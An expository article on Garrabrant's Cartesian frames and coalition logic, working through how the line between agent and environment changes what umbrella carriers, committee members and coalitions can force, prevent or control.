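# Subagents and superagents: how drawing the line between agent and environment changes what an agent can force

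## What it means for an agent to force an outcome

In decision theory and game theory, an agent is anything whose behaviour a theorist treats as a choice among options, and its environment is everything else that affects the result. The boundary between them depends partly on who describes the situation. A company, its sales department, or one clerk in that department can each be treated as a single agent. Each description assigns different choices to the agent, which changes what the agent can guarantee. A Cartesian frame is a mathematical object that represents one such division. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, introduced it in 2020, largely to compare different divisions of the same world and to make precise how a smaller agent (a subagent) can be part of a larger one (a superagent).

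Most formal work on agents starts from a fixed division between agent and environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) presents a current version of the usual model. Its interface consists of two finite sets, the actions an agent can send out and the observations it can receive. An agent is a rule that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each possible next action, and an environment is a rule that does the same for observations. The two take turns, possibly forever. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, but the interface comes first and everything else is defined relative to it.

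This is usually good enough for a thermostat or a chess program, but a football match is harder. The team is a reasonable choice of agent. Its options are combinations of what eleven players do, and its environment includes the opponents, the referee and the state of the pitch. The goalkeeper is an equally reasonable choice, in which case the other ten players become part of the environment. With fixed interfaces, these are two separate models of the same match, and neither includes the fact that the goalkeeper's dive is part of the team's move. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives an example with more layers, a corporation in which a personal assistant might be a subagent of the sales department and of the whole firm, but not of the finance department.

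*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency needs a reference frame, because each property that earlier writers proposed as essential to agency needs one. The paper is about what could determine whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent. Cartesian frames address a narrower question. They start from a decision to treat something as making choices, which the mathematics allows even for a rock, and describe what those choices can bring about.

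### Worlds, options and the frame

A possible world is one complete way things could turn out, at a chosen level of detail, and W is the set of all possible worlds. For a bookmaker, W might contain three worlds (home win, draw, away win), while a coach may want a separate world for every possible sequence of passes. A property is a subset of W. In the bookmaker's W, "the home side does not lose" is the subset {home win, draw}.

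A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function from A × E to W. The function takes one option from each side and returns the resulting world. When A and E are finite, the frame is a matrix with the agent's options as rows.

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
| a₂ | w₄ | w₅ | w₆ |
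| a₃ | w₇ | w₈ | w₉ |

If the agent takes a₃ and the environment is in e₁, the world is w₇, so a₃ · e₁ = w₇. The nine entries need not all differ, since several pairs often lead to the same world. Much of the theory consists of inferring facts about the agent from the pattern of repeats.

A row can be more than a single action. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) describes rows as possible ways the agent can choose to be, so a row can be a complete plan for a season, with whole histories as the worlds. The frame has no built-in representation of time. A column fixes everything outside the agent that makes a difference, whether that is the weather, other people's decisions or a fact the agent doesn't know.

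A frame is laid out like a payoff table from game theory. Replacing each world with a pair of payoffs turns the frame into a game in normal form, in which each player picks a complete strategy at the start. Garrabrant deliberately leaves the payoffs out. A frame lists what the agent could do, but not what it wants or which row it will pick. A user of the theory can add preferences. The agent's free choice among rows is an assumption that the theory does not prove. Someone who believes that physics settled the goalkeeper's dive long ago can still write down the goalkeeper's frame as a description of the match from the goalkeeper's point of view.

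### Forcing, preventing and controlling

An agent can force a set of worlds S if one of its options leads into S whatever the environment does. Garrabrant's word is "ensure", and the formula is

Ensure(C) = { S ⊆ W : for some a in A, for all e in E, a · e lies in S }.

An agent can force S if some row of the matrix lies wholly inside S, and can prevent S if some row lies wholly outside it. Preventing S is the same as forcing its complement. An agent controls S if it can both force and prevent it. An agent that can force S can also force every set that contains S. For example, a team that can guarantee a win can guarantee "a win or a draw". But an agent that controls S may not control every set that contains S.

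A simple example comes from the slides of Garrabrant's October 2020 talk on *Cartesian Frames*. An agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will be rainy or sunny. The possible worlds are ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun).

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

W has four worlds and therefore sixteen subsets. The agent can force seven of them: {ur, us} by taking the umbrella, {nr, ns} by leaving it, all four sets of three worlds, and W itself. It controls only {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, which describe whether it has an umbrella. The agent can force {ur, us, nr}, "umbrella or rain", by taking the umbrella, but it doesn't control this set because it can't prevent it. If the agent leaves the umbrella, it may still rain.

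The order of "some" and "all" in the formula matters because, to force a set, an agent needs one option that works against every column. The set S = {ur, ns} contains the worlds in which the agent has an umbrella exactly when it needs one. The right row for rain is different from the right row for sun, and the agent has to choose a row without knowing the column, so it cannot force S.

If the agent can look out of the window before choosing, it gains two options: to carry the umbrella only if it rains, and to carry it only if the sun shines.

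| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |
| umbrella only if rain | ur | ns |
| umbrella only if sun | nr | us |

The third row lies inside {ur, ns}, so the agent can now force the set that was out of reach. It forces nine sets in all and controls four. Of the six sets with two worlds, the only ones it cannot force are {ur, nr} and {us, ns}, which are "it rains" and "it is sunny". A look out of the window has given the agent control over whether its umbrella matches the weather, and none over the weather. (The theory defines observing by the presence of such conditional rows.)

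The matrix is the same whichever rows we treat as the basic options. We can start with the first two rows and treat the other two as policies built from them. Garrabrant points out in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that we can just as well start with "match the rain" and "match the sun", and treat always carrying an umbrella as the compound policy.

### The meteor

Garrabrant's third example keeps the four rows and adds one column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. In that column, every row leads to the same new world, m.

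| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us | m |
| no umbrella | nr | ns | m |
| umbrella only if rain | ur | ns | m |
| umbrella only if sun | nr | us | m |

The agent now controls nothing. Every row contains m, so any set the agent can force must contain m, any set it can prevent must leave m out, and no set can do both. The agent can still force {ur, us, m}, "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella", and it can still prevent {ur, us} by leaving the umbrella at home. But it can no longer force {ur, us}, because nothing it does guarantees an umbrella in m, where it never existed.

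This result is harsh for such a remote event because "for all e" gives every column the same weight, as a frame contains no probabilities. How much an agent controls therefore depends on which columns the modeller includes, and a modeller can remove any agent's control by adding the right columns. Garrabrant mentions two ways to handle this. One is to consider separately what the agent can force and what it can prevent. The other is to delete the column openly and claim control only on the assumption that no meteor strikes. The second seems closer to how people ordinarily talk about guarantees, since a builder who promises to finish by June isn't accounting for meteor strikes.

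### The same worlds under other divisions

The umbrella examples so far have changed the agent's information and the list of possible environments. Garrabrant also keeps the four original worlds and moves the line between agent and environment. At one extreme, the agent is a bystander, and the environment includes both the weather and the choice about the umbrella. This frame has one row and four columns, and the agent can force only W, the set of all four worlds, which is guaranteed anyway. At the other extreme, the agent includes both the original agent and the weather. This frame has four rows and one column. Each row gives a different world, so the agent can force any nonempty set. The counts below for these two frames follow directly from the definitions.

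| Agent | Rows × columns | Sets it can force | Sets it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 1 × 4 | 1 of 16 | 0 |
| Umbrella carrier, weather unseen | 2 × 2 | 7 of 16 | 2 |
| Umbrella carrier, weather seen | 4 × 2 | 9 of 16 | 4 |
| Carrier and weather together | 4 × 1 | 15 of 16 | 14 |
| Umbrella carrier, weather seen, meteor possible | 4 × 3 | 9 of 32 | 0 |

The matrices for the bystander, the first umbrella carrier and the all-inclusive agent contain the same four worlds and differ only in where the line between agent and environment is drawn. The bystander controls no sets, the umbrella carrier controls two, and the all-inclusive agent controls fourteen.

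### Adding, removing and merging rows and columns

Adding rows to a matrix or removing columns never reduces what its agent can force. If every entry in a row is in S, adding other rows doesn't change that, and removing columns leaves fewer entries that must be in S. The same holds for what the agent can prevent, and so for what it can control. The definition also allows frames with no columns, where "for all e" is true of anything, so an agent with at least one option counts as forcing even the empty set.

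Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of adding a row. A driver can take the seaside road, which is lovely in the sun but slow in the rain, or the highway, which is always quick but never pretty. Each world is a number for how much she likes the drive. She then discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway, has a nice view and is unaffected by the weather.

| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
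|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With two roads, she could force "5 or better" but not "6 or better", since the seaside road might turn out to be a 1. The third road lets her force "6 or better". She can also always prevent it by taking the highway, so she now controls it, though getting a 7 still depends on luck.

Adding a copy of an existing row doesn't change which sets the agent can force, because forcing depends only on which worlds appear in each row. Suppose the umbrella carrier owns a red umbrella and a blue one, and W records only whether it has an umbrella. The rows for the two umbrellas are then both ur, us, so one can be deleted. In general, two rows are duplicates if a₀ · e = a₁ · e for every e, and two columns are duplicates if they agree in every row. Garrabrant and colleagues call two frames biextensionally equivalent,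 and treat them as the same situation, if they become the same matrix, apart from labels and order, after all duplicates are deleted.

Whether two rows are duplicates depends on the level of detail in W. If the worlds record the colour of the umbrella, the red row and the blue row differ, and the agent controls one more thing. Less detail can create duplicates. In another example from the 2021 paper, a person chooses whether to ask for chocolate, and there are four possible environments: only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. As long as W separates apples from oranges, all four columns differ. If W records only how much the person enjoys the snack, and both fruits score the same, the four columns shrink to two, "fruit only" and "fruit and chocolate", even though the person's decision hasn't changed.

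### Where the idea came from

Garrabrant published the theory as a sequence of twelve posts on the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum between 22 October and 11 November 2020. It was motivated by "Embedded Agency", his earlier work with Abram Demski. They had observed that theoretical agents such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, are separate from their environment, much as Descartes thought the soul was separate from the body, whereas any real agent is part of the world it acts on. A Cartesian frame keeps this separation but treats it as one description among several. The name refers both to Descartes and to the Cartesian product A × E, the set of all pairs of options.

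Besides Hutter's model, Garrabrant names game theory and Judea Pearl's work on causality as influences. Pearl infers which variables affect which from their joint probability distribution. Garrabrant hoped to infer similarly, from just a matrix of worlds, what the agent can observe, what it can control and in what order things happen. The usual model has to assume its inputs, outputs and time steps.

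Frames are exactly what mathematicians already called Chu spaces, a common generalisation of matrices, algebras and partially ordered sets. Garrabrant gave them a second name because of the reading in terms of agents and choices. The 2021 paper presents part of the theory to philosophers. According to the paper, decision theory mostly evaluates acts that are already available, while frames are a tool for studying the sets of acts themselves. The paper also contrasts the theory of frames with social choice theory, which studies how to combine individuals' rankings of the same alternatives into a group preference. The theory of frames combines actions instead, and a group can have options that none of its members has.

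## A committee's decision and one member's decision, worked through

A group of three voters can do what no member can do alone. Ana, Ben and Cleo form a committee. Each votes yes or no on a motion without seeing the other votes, and the motion passes if at least two vote yes. The example is invented, and its matrices follow from the definitions alone.

### Eight ways to split one vote

For now, let W = {pass, fail}. W has four subsets, but only {pass} and {fail} matter, because every agent here can force W and none can force the empty set. To control the result, an agent must be able to force each of them.

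A choice point is a place where the vote could go one way or another. There are three, one for each ballot. Each belongs to either the agent or the environment, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to draw the line. One split gives the agent all three ballots, three give it two, three give it one, and one gives it none. Game theorists use "coalition" for any set of individuals whose choices they treat as one joint choice. Ana and Ben are a coalition in this sense even if they have never spoken.

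The matrix has one row for each combination of the agent's ballots and one column for each combination of the other ballots. If the agent is Ana, that makes two rows and four columns.

| | Ben yes, Cleo yes | Ben yes, Cleo no | Ben no, Cleo yes | Ben no, Cleo no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana yes | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Ana no | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The two middle columns are duplicates, so one of them can go.

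| | both others yes | others split | both others no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana yes | pass | pass | fail |
| Ana no | pass | fail | fail |

The last step is to read along the rows. Neither row contains only passes and neither contains only fails, so Ana can force neither result. Her vote makes a difference in the middle column, but she doesn't choose the column. (How likely that column is, the frame leaves open.)

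If the agent is Ana and Ben together, the table has four rows and two columns. The rows "Ana yes, Ben no" and "Ana no, Ben yes" are duplicates, which leaves three distinct rows.

| | Cleo yes | Cleo no |
|---|---|---|
| both yes | pass | pass |
| split | pass | fail |
| both no | fail | fail |

The top row is all passes and the bottom row is all fails. The pair can force either result, so it controls the result.

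For the whole committee there are eight rows and one column, because nothing is left for the environment to determine. Four rows give "pass" and four give "fail", so deleting duplicates leaves two rows.

| | no ballots left |
|---|---|
| two or three yes votes | pass |
| none or one | fail |

The whole committee also controls the result, but its matrix is smaller than the pair's. The pair has a middle row in which Ana and Ben cancel out and leave the decision to Cleo. The whole committee has no such row, since nobody outside it is left to decide. Two agents can therefore force the same sets and still have different frames.

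| Agent | Number of splits | Matrix before and after deleting duplicates | Can force passage | Can force failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1 | 1 × 8, then 1 × 2 | no | no |
| one member | 3 | 2 × 4, then 2 × 3 | no | no |
| a pair | 3 | 4 × 2, then 3 × 2 | yes | yes |
| all three | 1 | 8 × 1, then 2 × 1 | yes | yes |

### The view from the other side

The matrix for Ben and Cleo is the transpose of Ana's: her rows, (pass, pass, fail) and (pass, fail, fail), are their columns. Transposing a matrix swaps agent and environment, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the resulting frame the dual. The eight splits therefore form four dual pairs, and only four of the matrices need working out.

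The dual also limits what the two sides of a split can do. Suppose one side could force passage and the other could force failure. The first side would have a row of all passes and the second a column of all fails, and the cell where they meet would have to be both a pass and a fail. So if Ben and Cleo can force passage, Ana cannot force failure, and if they can also force failure, she cannot force passage. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, proves this for coalitions in general: if a coalition controls a result, everyone outside it can force neither that result nor its opposite.

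The converse fails. Wang's counterexample is the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up.

| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| heads | match | mismatch |
| tails | mismatch | match |

No row or column is uniform, so neither player alone can force a match or a mismatch, but the two together can force either. In the committee with a majority rule, by contrast, exactly one side of every split controls the result. This can fail under a different voting rule.

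### Unanimity, and its mirror image

Suppose the motion now needs all three votes. Ana's matrix again has four columns at first, but three of them are duplicates.

| | both others yes | at least one other no |
|---|---|---|
| Ana yes | pass | fail |
| Ana no | fail | fail |

The motion fails everywhere in the second row, so Ana can force failure by voting no. She cannot force passage, because that also depends on the others' votes. The matrix for Ana and Ben together is the same, with "both yes" in the top row and every other combination in the bottom row. Ana gains no further control over the result by joining Ben, because they still need Cleo's vote to pass the motion, and either of them could already block it.

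At the opposite extreme, a single yes vote is enough.

| | at least one other yes | both others no |
|---|---|---|
| Ana yes | pass | pass |
| Ana no | pass | fail |

Ana can now force passage but not failure. Wang's example of this position is an emergency shutdown that any of several monitors can trigger but no single monitor can prevent.

Wang's paper concerns Coalition Logic, Pauly's formal language for describing what coalitions can guarantee. Earlier work in that language had treated inability as simply the absence of ability. By that standard, Ana is equally unable to force passage under majority rule and under unanimity, even though under unanimity she can block every motion. Wang therefore asks whether each coalition can force a result and whether it can force the opposite. The answers give four positions: full control (both), "positive determination" (only the result), "adverse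 determination" (only its opposite) and "full inability" (neither). As the quota rises from one vote to three, Ana moves from positive determination through full inability to adverse determination, without ever having full control.

A fully unable agent can still affect the result. Suppose Dan fills in a ballot that nobody counts. He can force neither result, exactly like Ana under majority rule. The two can force the same sets, but their matrices differ. Dan's two rows are duplicates, so his matrix shrinks to the single row (pass, fail), while Ana keeps two different rows. Game theorists call a voter like Dan a dummy, meaning that adding him to a coalition never changes what it can achieve. Ana is not a dummy, because she and Ben together control the result. Wang makes the same point about Matching Pennies, where each player is fully unable alone and indispensable to the pair.

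### The quota formula

The pattern holds for any committee with equal votes. Suppose the committee has n members, the motion passes if at least q of them vote yes (with q between 1 and n), and the agent is a coalition of k members.

The coalition can force the motion to pass exactly when k ≥ q. Its best option is for all k members to vote yes. In the worst column, everybody else votes no, so the motion gets exactly k yes votes. If k ≥ q, the motion passes in that column and in every other, since extra yes votes never hurt it. If k < q, the motion fails in that column whichever row the coalition chooses, because the coalition can cast at most k yes votes.

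The coalition's best option for forcing failure is for all k members to vote no. In the worst column, everybody else votes yes, which makes n − k yes votes. The motion still fails if n − k < q, which for whole numbers is the same as k ≥ n − q + 1. Otherwise the others have enough votes to pass it whichever row the coalition chooses, so the coalition can force failure exactly when k ≥ n − q + 1.

For three members, the two conditions give this table.

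| Size of coalition | q = 1 (any yes) | q = 2 (majority) | q = 3 (unanimity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | neither | neither | neither |
| k = 1 | passage only | neither | failure only |
| k = 2 | passage only | both | failure only |
| k = 3 | both | both | both |

An effectivity function is a list of the sets of outcomes that each coalition can force. Each of the last three columns amounts to one, except that it omits the set W, which every coalition can force.

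The two thresholds, q and n − q + 1, add up to n + 1. Raising the quota by one vote means that passing a motion takes one more member and blocking it takes one fewer, so a committee with equal votes cannot make both harder at once. The thresholds are equal only if q = (n + 1)/2, which requires an odd number of members. In that case alone, one side of every split has full control and the other has none.

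Game theorists reach the same result through simple games. A simple game specifies which coalitions are winning, and a winning coalition must stay winning when others join it. In a committee, a winning coalition is one that can force passage. In *The topology of simple games*, Valentiner and Volić (2025) call a game "constant sum" if every split has one winning and one losing side. Their example of a game that isn't constant sum is a committee of four with a quota of three, because if it splits into two pairs, both sides are losing. By the formula, each pair can force failure, since 2 ≥ 4 − 3 + 1, but neither can force passage.

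A losing coalition can therefore still have power, though sources differ on the terms for it. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) calls a coalition blocking if everybody outside it together makes a losing coalition, which means the blocking coalition can force failure. Valentiner and Volić also require the blocking coalition itself to be losing. Under majority rule, Ana and Ben are blocking by the first definition but not by the second, because they are also winning. A single voter who can block has a veto. *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) defines a voter with a veto as one who belongs to every winning coalition, which is equivalent because the others can then never win without that voter. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has a veto when the Council votes on a resolution.

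Either of the two results can be labelled "passing". Valentiner and Volić mention the American jury, which fits either extreme. Suppose a jury of twelve must be unanimous to convict. If "pass" means conviction, the quota is twelve guilty votes, and any juror can force failure. If "pass" means no conviction, the quota is one not-guilty vote, and any juror can force passage. Each juror has the same power under both labels. In general, swapping the labels turns a quota of q among n voters into one of n − q + 1.

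With unequal votes, the conditions change only slightly. A coalition holding w of the t total votes can force passage when w ≥ q and failure when t − w < q, where q is the quota. Valentiner and Volić give an example in which three voters hold 4, 3 and 2 votes and the quota is 5. Any two of them reach the quota together and nobody reaches it alone, so the winning coalitions and all eight matrices are the same as for Ana's committee under majority rule. The voter with 4 votes, like the voter with 2, can force neither result alone.

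### An event that nobody on the committee decides

So far the whole committee has controlled the result under every rule, because the three ballots alone determine it. Now suppose a court may annul the vote, and let W = {pass, fail, void}.

| | vote stands | court annuls |
|---|---|---|
| enough yes votes | pass | void |
| too few | fail | void |

Every row now contains "void", so the committee controls nothing, like the umbrella carrier under threat of a meteor. It can still force the outcome into {pass, void}, meaning the motion passes if the vote stands, or into {fail, void}.

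Perhaps the law treats an annulled vote as a failed motion. Then "void" and "fail" are the same world.

| | vote stands | court annuls |
|---|---|---|
| enough yes votes | pass | fail |
| too few | fail | fail |

This matrix is the same as a single member's under unanimity. The whole committee can now force failure but not passage, as if the court were another member with a veto.

The court's decision is a fourth choice point, which raises the number of splits to sixteen and makes the committee and the court together the largest agent. That agent has one column, so it again controls everything. If the outside event were a fire in the building, counting it as a choice point would put the fire inside the agent, and nobody could choose among that agent's options.

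Standard Coalition Logic assumes that once every individual in the model has chosen, only one outcome is possible, so nothing further depends on the environment. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) calls this assumption determinism, lists it as one of three behind the standard models, and develops a logic without them. A modeller who keeps the assumption has to count the court as a player. In a Cartesian frame, the court can stay in the environment as an extra column.

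### The same vote in more detail

In the majority-rule example, the worlds "pass" and "fail" leave out how each member voted. A finer description treats each full record of the vote as a world. For example, YNN means that Ana voted yes and the other two voted no. There are eight records, and Ana's matrix contains each of them once.

| | Ben yes, Cleo yes | Ben yes, Cleo no | Ben no, Cleo yes | Ben no, Cleo no |
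|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana yes | YYY | YYN | YNY | YNN |
| Ana no | NYY | NYN | NNY | NNN |

The columns are now all different. Ana can force the set {YYY, YYN, YNY, YNN}, "Ana votes yes", and can prevent it by voting no, so she controls it. She controlled nothing over {pass, fail}. She can force 31 of the 256 sets of records and controls two of them, "Ana votes yes" and "Ana votes no".

Passage is now the set {YYY, YYN, YNY, NYY}. She still can't force passage, because her top row contains YNN, which is outside this set, and she still can't prevent it, because her bottom row contains NYY, which is inside the set.

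This is no accident. *Coarse* worlds can never give an agent power over an event, or take it away, as long as the event can be expressed in both descriptions. Let W be the fine worlds and V the coarse ones, and let p be the function that takes each fine world to the coarse world it belongs to, so that p(YYN) = pass. The coarse matrix comes from the fine one by replacing each entry a · e with p(a · e). Now take any set T of coarse worlds, and let S be the matching set of fine worlds, all those w for which p(w) is in T. For any row a, the following statements are equivalent:

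- in the coarse matrix, row a lies wholly inside T;
- for every e in E, p(a · e) is in T;
- for every e in E, a · e is in S;
- in the fine matrix, row a lies wholly inside S.

The second and third statements are equivalent by the definition of S, so some row forces T in the coarse matrix exactly when some row forces S in the fine one. The worlds outside T correspond to the worlds outside S, so the same argument applies to preventing, and therefore to controlling. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post in Garrabrant's sequence, states the result for forcing and controlling and calls the proof trivial.

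A coarse description cannot express some events. A set of fine worlds can still be expressed after merging only if it contains each merged group completely or not at all. "Ana votes yes" contains YNN but not NNN, and both of those records become "fail", so the coarse description cannot express it. Of the 256 sets of records, only four can still be expressed: the empty set, passage, failure and the set of all records.

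Even when a set of fine worlds doesn't survive, an agent that can force it can also force the set of all coarse worlds that its members belong to. Under majority rule, this doesn't help Ana. The set "Ana votes yes" contains both passing and failing records, so it becomes {pass, fail}, which was guaranteed anyway. Under unanimity, every record in "Ana votes no" is a failure, so Ana can force failure by voting no.

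In the jury example, the choice of worlds can hide a distinction that matters. Suppose acquittal also needs unanimity, and a jury that cannot agree is hung. A juror's matrix over {convict, acquit, hung} is then as follows.

| | all others guilty | all others not guilty | others split |
|---|---|---|---|
| votes guilty | convict | hung | hung |
| votes not guilty | hung | acquit | hung |

The juror can force {acquit, hung} by voting not guilty. If the only coarse worlds are "conviction" and "no conviction", the juror can therefore force "no conviction", as the proof requires. But the juror cannot force acquittal, so a modeller who labels the "no conviction" world "acquittal" would credit one juror with a power that all twelve jurors have only together.

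In an edition of the Alignment Newsletter about Garrabrant's sequence, Rohin Shah gives an example that deliberately involves nothing like a person. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets, which are its environment, melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if one does and cool if neither does. Over these three worlds, the atmosphere can force "neutral or warmer" and prevent "hot", but it controls nothing. Shah then describes the same situation with four worlds, one for each combination of the two events. It follows from the definitions that the atmosphere then controls one thing, whether it traps sunlight, but still not whether the world is hot.

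Suppose the votes are open and Cleo votes last. Each of her options is now a policy that specifies her vote for each of the four combinations of Ana's and Ben's votes, so she has 2⁴ = 16 rows. Over {pass, fail}, only four of these rows are distinct, and each contains both results, because the motion passes whenever Ana and Ben both vote yes and fails whenever both vote no. So even with the extra information, Cleo can force neither result. Over the full records, she gains control of "Cleo votes the same way as Ana", which she couldn't force when the ballots were secret.

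The level of detail affects whether an agent can observe something, but not whether it can force it. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* illustrates this with an AI that receives a number and must say whether it is prime. The AI can work out the answer, which makes it hot, or give a fixed answer without thinking and stay cool. It can also answer wrongly on purpose, or waste energy and then give a fixed answer. If the worlds record only whether the number is prime and whether the answer is right, the AI has every conditional option it needs, such as "say prime if the number is prime, and otherwise say not prime", so by the definition it can observe whether the number is prime. If the worlds also record heat, that option would have to leave the AI as cool as the two fixed answers it combines. No option does this, because getting both cases right takes computation. The AI can then no longer observe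 whether the number is prime, even though both descriptions can express the question.

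## Why a coalition can guarantee what its members cannot

Under majority rule, Ana can force neither result and Ben can force neither result, yet the two together can force either. One quantifier makes the difference. Let m(a, b, c) be the result when Ana casts ballot a, Ben casts b and Cleo casts c. Ana can force passage if

for some a, for all b, for all c: m(a, b, c) = pass.

Ana and Ben together can force passage if

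for some a, for some b, for all c: m(a, b, c) = pass.

The two conditions differ only in the words before b. If Ben is part of the environment, Ana needs a ballot that works however he votes, but if he is part of the agent, the two of them need only one pair of ballots that works. They can meet the second condition by both voting yes. No ballot of Ana's meets the first, because if Ben and Cleo both vote no, the motion fails however she votes.

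In the matrix, moving Ben into the agent splits each of Ana's rows in two. Her "yes" row has four cells (pass, pass, pass, fail), one for each combination of the other two ballots. The pair instead has a row for "both yes" (pass, pass) and a row for "Ana yes, Ben no" (pass, fail). The four cells are the same, but the only failure is now in the second row, so the first row contains only passes. If Cleo joins too, every row has only one cell.

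The same thing happens with numbers. Kroupa and Teheux (2014), in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, give each outcome a score on a finite scale from 0 to 1 and define what a coalition C can guarantee as

E(C, f) = max over C's options of (min over everyone else's options of f(outcome)),

where f is the score. "For some" has become a maximum and "for all" a minimum, so a new member turns a minimum into a maximum. Suppose the score is the share of yes votes. Ana alone can guarantee 1/3, any pair can guarantee 2/3, and the whole committee can guarantee 1.

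All these definitions assume that the coalition chooses without seeing what the others do. Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026) work out what coalitions can enforce when agents act in sequence. The definitions also count a joint option as available even if the members would never agree on it.

### Adding members never loses a guarantee

If a coalition C can force S, then any larger coalition D that contains C can force S too. Since C can force S, it has an option σ that leads into S whatever everybody else does. Let τ be any choice by the members of D who are not in C. The joint option (σ, τ) can only produce worlds that σ could already produce, because it fixes some of the choices that σ left open. All of those worlds are in S, so (σ, τ) forces S.

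The same argument applies to the complement of S, so D can also prevent whatever C can prevent, and D controls whatever C controls.

The proof requires each new member to have at least one option, because "for all b" implies "for some b" only if some b exists. If a member had no options, the larger coalition would have an empty matrix and could guarantee nothing, not even W.

### Writing down what every coalition can force

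An effectivity function collects these facts for all coalitions at once. If N is the set of individuals, the function E assigns to each coalition C ⊆ N the collection

E(C) = { S ⊆ W : for some joint option of C, for all joint options of the others, the resulting world lies in S }.

Social choice theorists were the first to study such functions systematically, as models of voting, according to *Algebraic Properties of Stochastic Effectivity Functions* (2014). The literature often uses "alpha power" for a set that a coalition can force. Chen and Ju (2025), in *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics*, credit this notion to a 1982 paper by Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg.

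For the committee under majority rule, with W = {pass, fail}, the whole function fits on two lines:

- E(nobody) = E(any one member) = { W }
- E(any pair) = E(all three) = { {pass}, {fail}, W }

These two lines leave out the options, so a reader cannot tell how anyone votes, or even that there are votes. The pair and the whole committee also look alike now, although the pair has a third row in which its two votes cancel out. Chen and Ju describe a second kind of list that keeps more information. An *actual* power is a set of worlds that some choice forces, where every world in the set is compatible with that choice. The pair has the actual powers {pass}, {fail} and {pass, fail}, while the whole committee has only the first two.

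Pauly turned effectivity functions into a formal language in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002), having outlined the idea in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999). Earlier logics of action recorded separately what each agent could bring about. If agent 1 could bring about one state and agent 2 another, such a logic left open what would happen when both acted at once. Pauly therefore attached a game to every state, so that the agents' actions together determine the next state. The formula [C]φ means that coalition C can guarantee φ. For the committee, [{Ana, Ben}]pass is true and [{Ana}]pass is false.

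Formulas can also contain other formulas. [{Ana, Ben}][{Cleo}]p means that Ana and Ben can bring about a state in which Cleo alone can guarantee p, as they could if they had the votes to make her chair. This expressive power makes formulas harder to check. Pauly shows that deciding whether a formula is true in at least one model is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. He traces the extra difficulty to agents' ability to combine their strategies when they form a coalition.

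### Five conditions on a list of powers

Not every assignment of powers to coalitions makes sense. Pauly calls an effectivity function playable if it meets five conditions. In these conditions, W∖X is the set of worlds outside X.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | ∅ ∉ E(C) | No coalition can force the impossible. |
| Safety | W ∈ E(C) | Every coalition can force that something happens. |
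| Outcome monotonicity | if X ∈ E(C) and X ⊆ Y, then Y ∈ E(C) | Whoever can force a result can force any weaker result. |
| N-maximality | if W∖X ∉ E(∅), then X ∈ E(N) | If X is not ruled out in advance, everybody together can force it. |
| Superadditivity | X ∩ Y ∈ E(C ∪ D) for all X ∈ E(C) and all Y ∈ E(D), provided that C and D share no members | Separate coalitions can combine their guarantees. |

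The majority committee meets all five conditions. Liveness and safety hold because the empty set appears on neither of its two lines and W appears on both. Outcome monotonicity holds because the only set larger than {pass} or {fail} is W. The empty coalition can force only W, not {pass} or {fail}, so N-maximality requires that the whole committee be able to force each of them, and it can.

Superadditivity also holds. Two disjoint coalitions drawn from three people cannot both have two members, so at least one of them can force only W. If that coalition is D, then Y = W and X ∩ Y is just X. Superadditivity then requires only that C ∪ D can force whatever C can force, which the previous proof established. Wang uses the same step in the opposite direction to derive, from safety and superadditivity, that adding members never loses a guarantee.

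N-maximality fails in the version of the example where a court may annul the vote. The empty coalition cannot force {fail, void}, but the three voters cannot force {pass}, because the court may annul the vote. N-maximality therefore plays much the same role as determinism, and both hold again if the court is counted as a fourth player.

The conditions can rule out some assignments of powers. Suppose someone drafts by-laws under which Ana alone can guarantee that a motion passes and Ben alone can guarantee that it fails. By superadditivity, Ana and Ben together could force {pass} ∩ {fail}. This set is empty, which violates liveness, so no voting procedure could implement these by-laws.

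### Superadditivity is only a lower bound

To prove superadditivity for an ordinary game, suppose C's option σ always leads into X and D's option τ always leads into Y. If C plays σ and D plays τ, the result lies in X because of σ and in Y because of τ, so it lies in X ∩ Y. (The proof takes for granted that C can play σ while D plays τ.)

Superadditivity gives only a lower bound on what a merged coalition can force. In the committee, Ana and Ben can each force only W, so superadditivity guarantees only that the pair can force W ∩ W = W. But together they can force either {pass} or {fail}. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini note in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* that a merged coalition can in general have more power than follows from the separate abilities of its parts.

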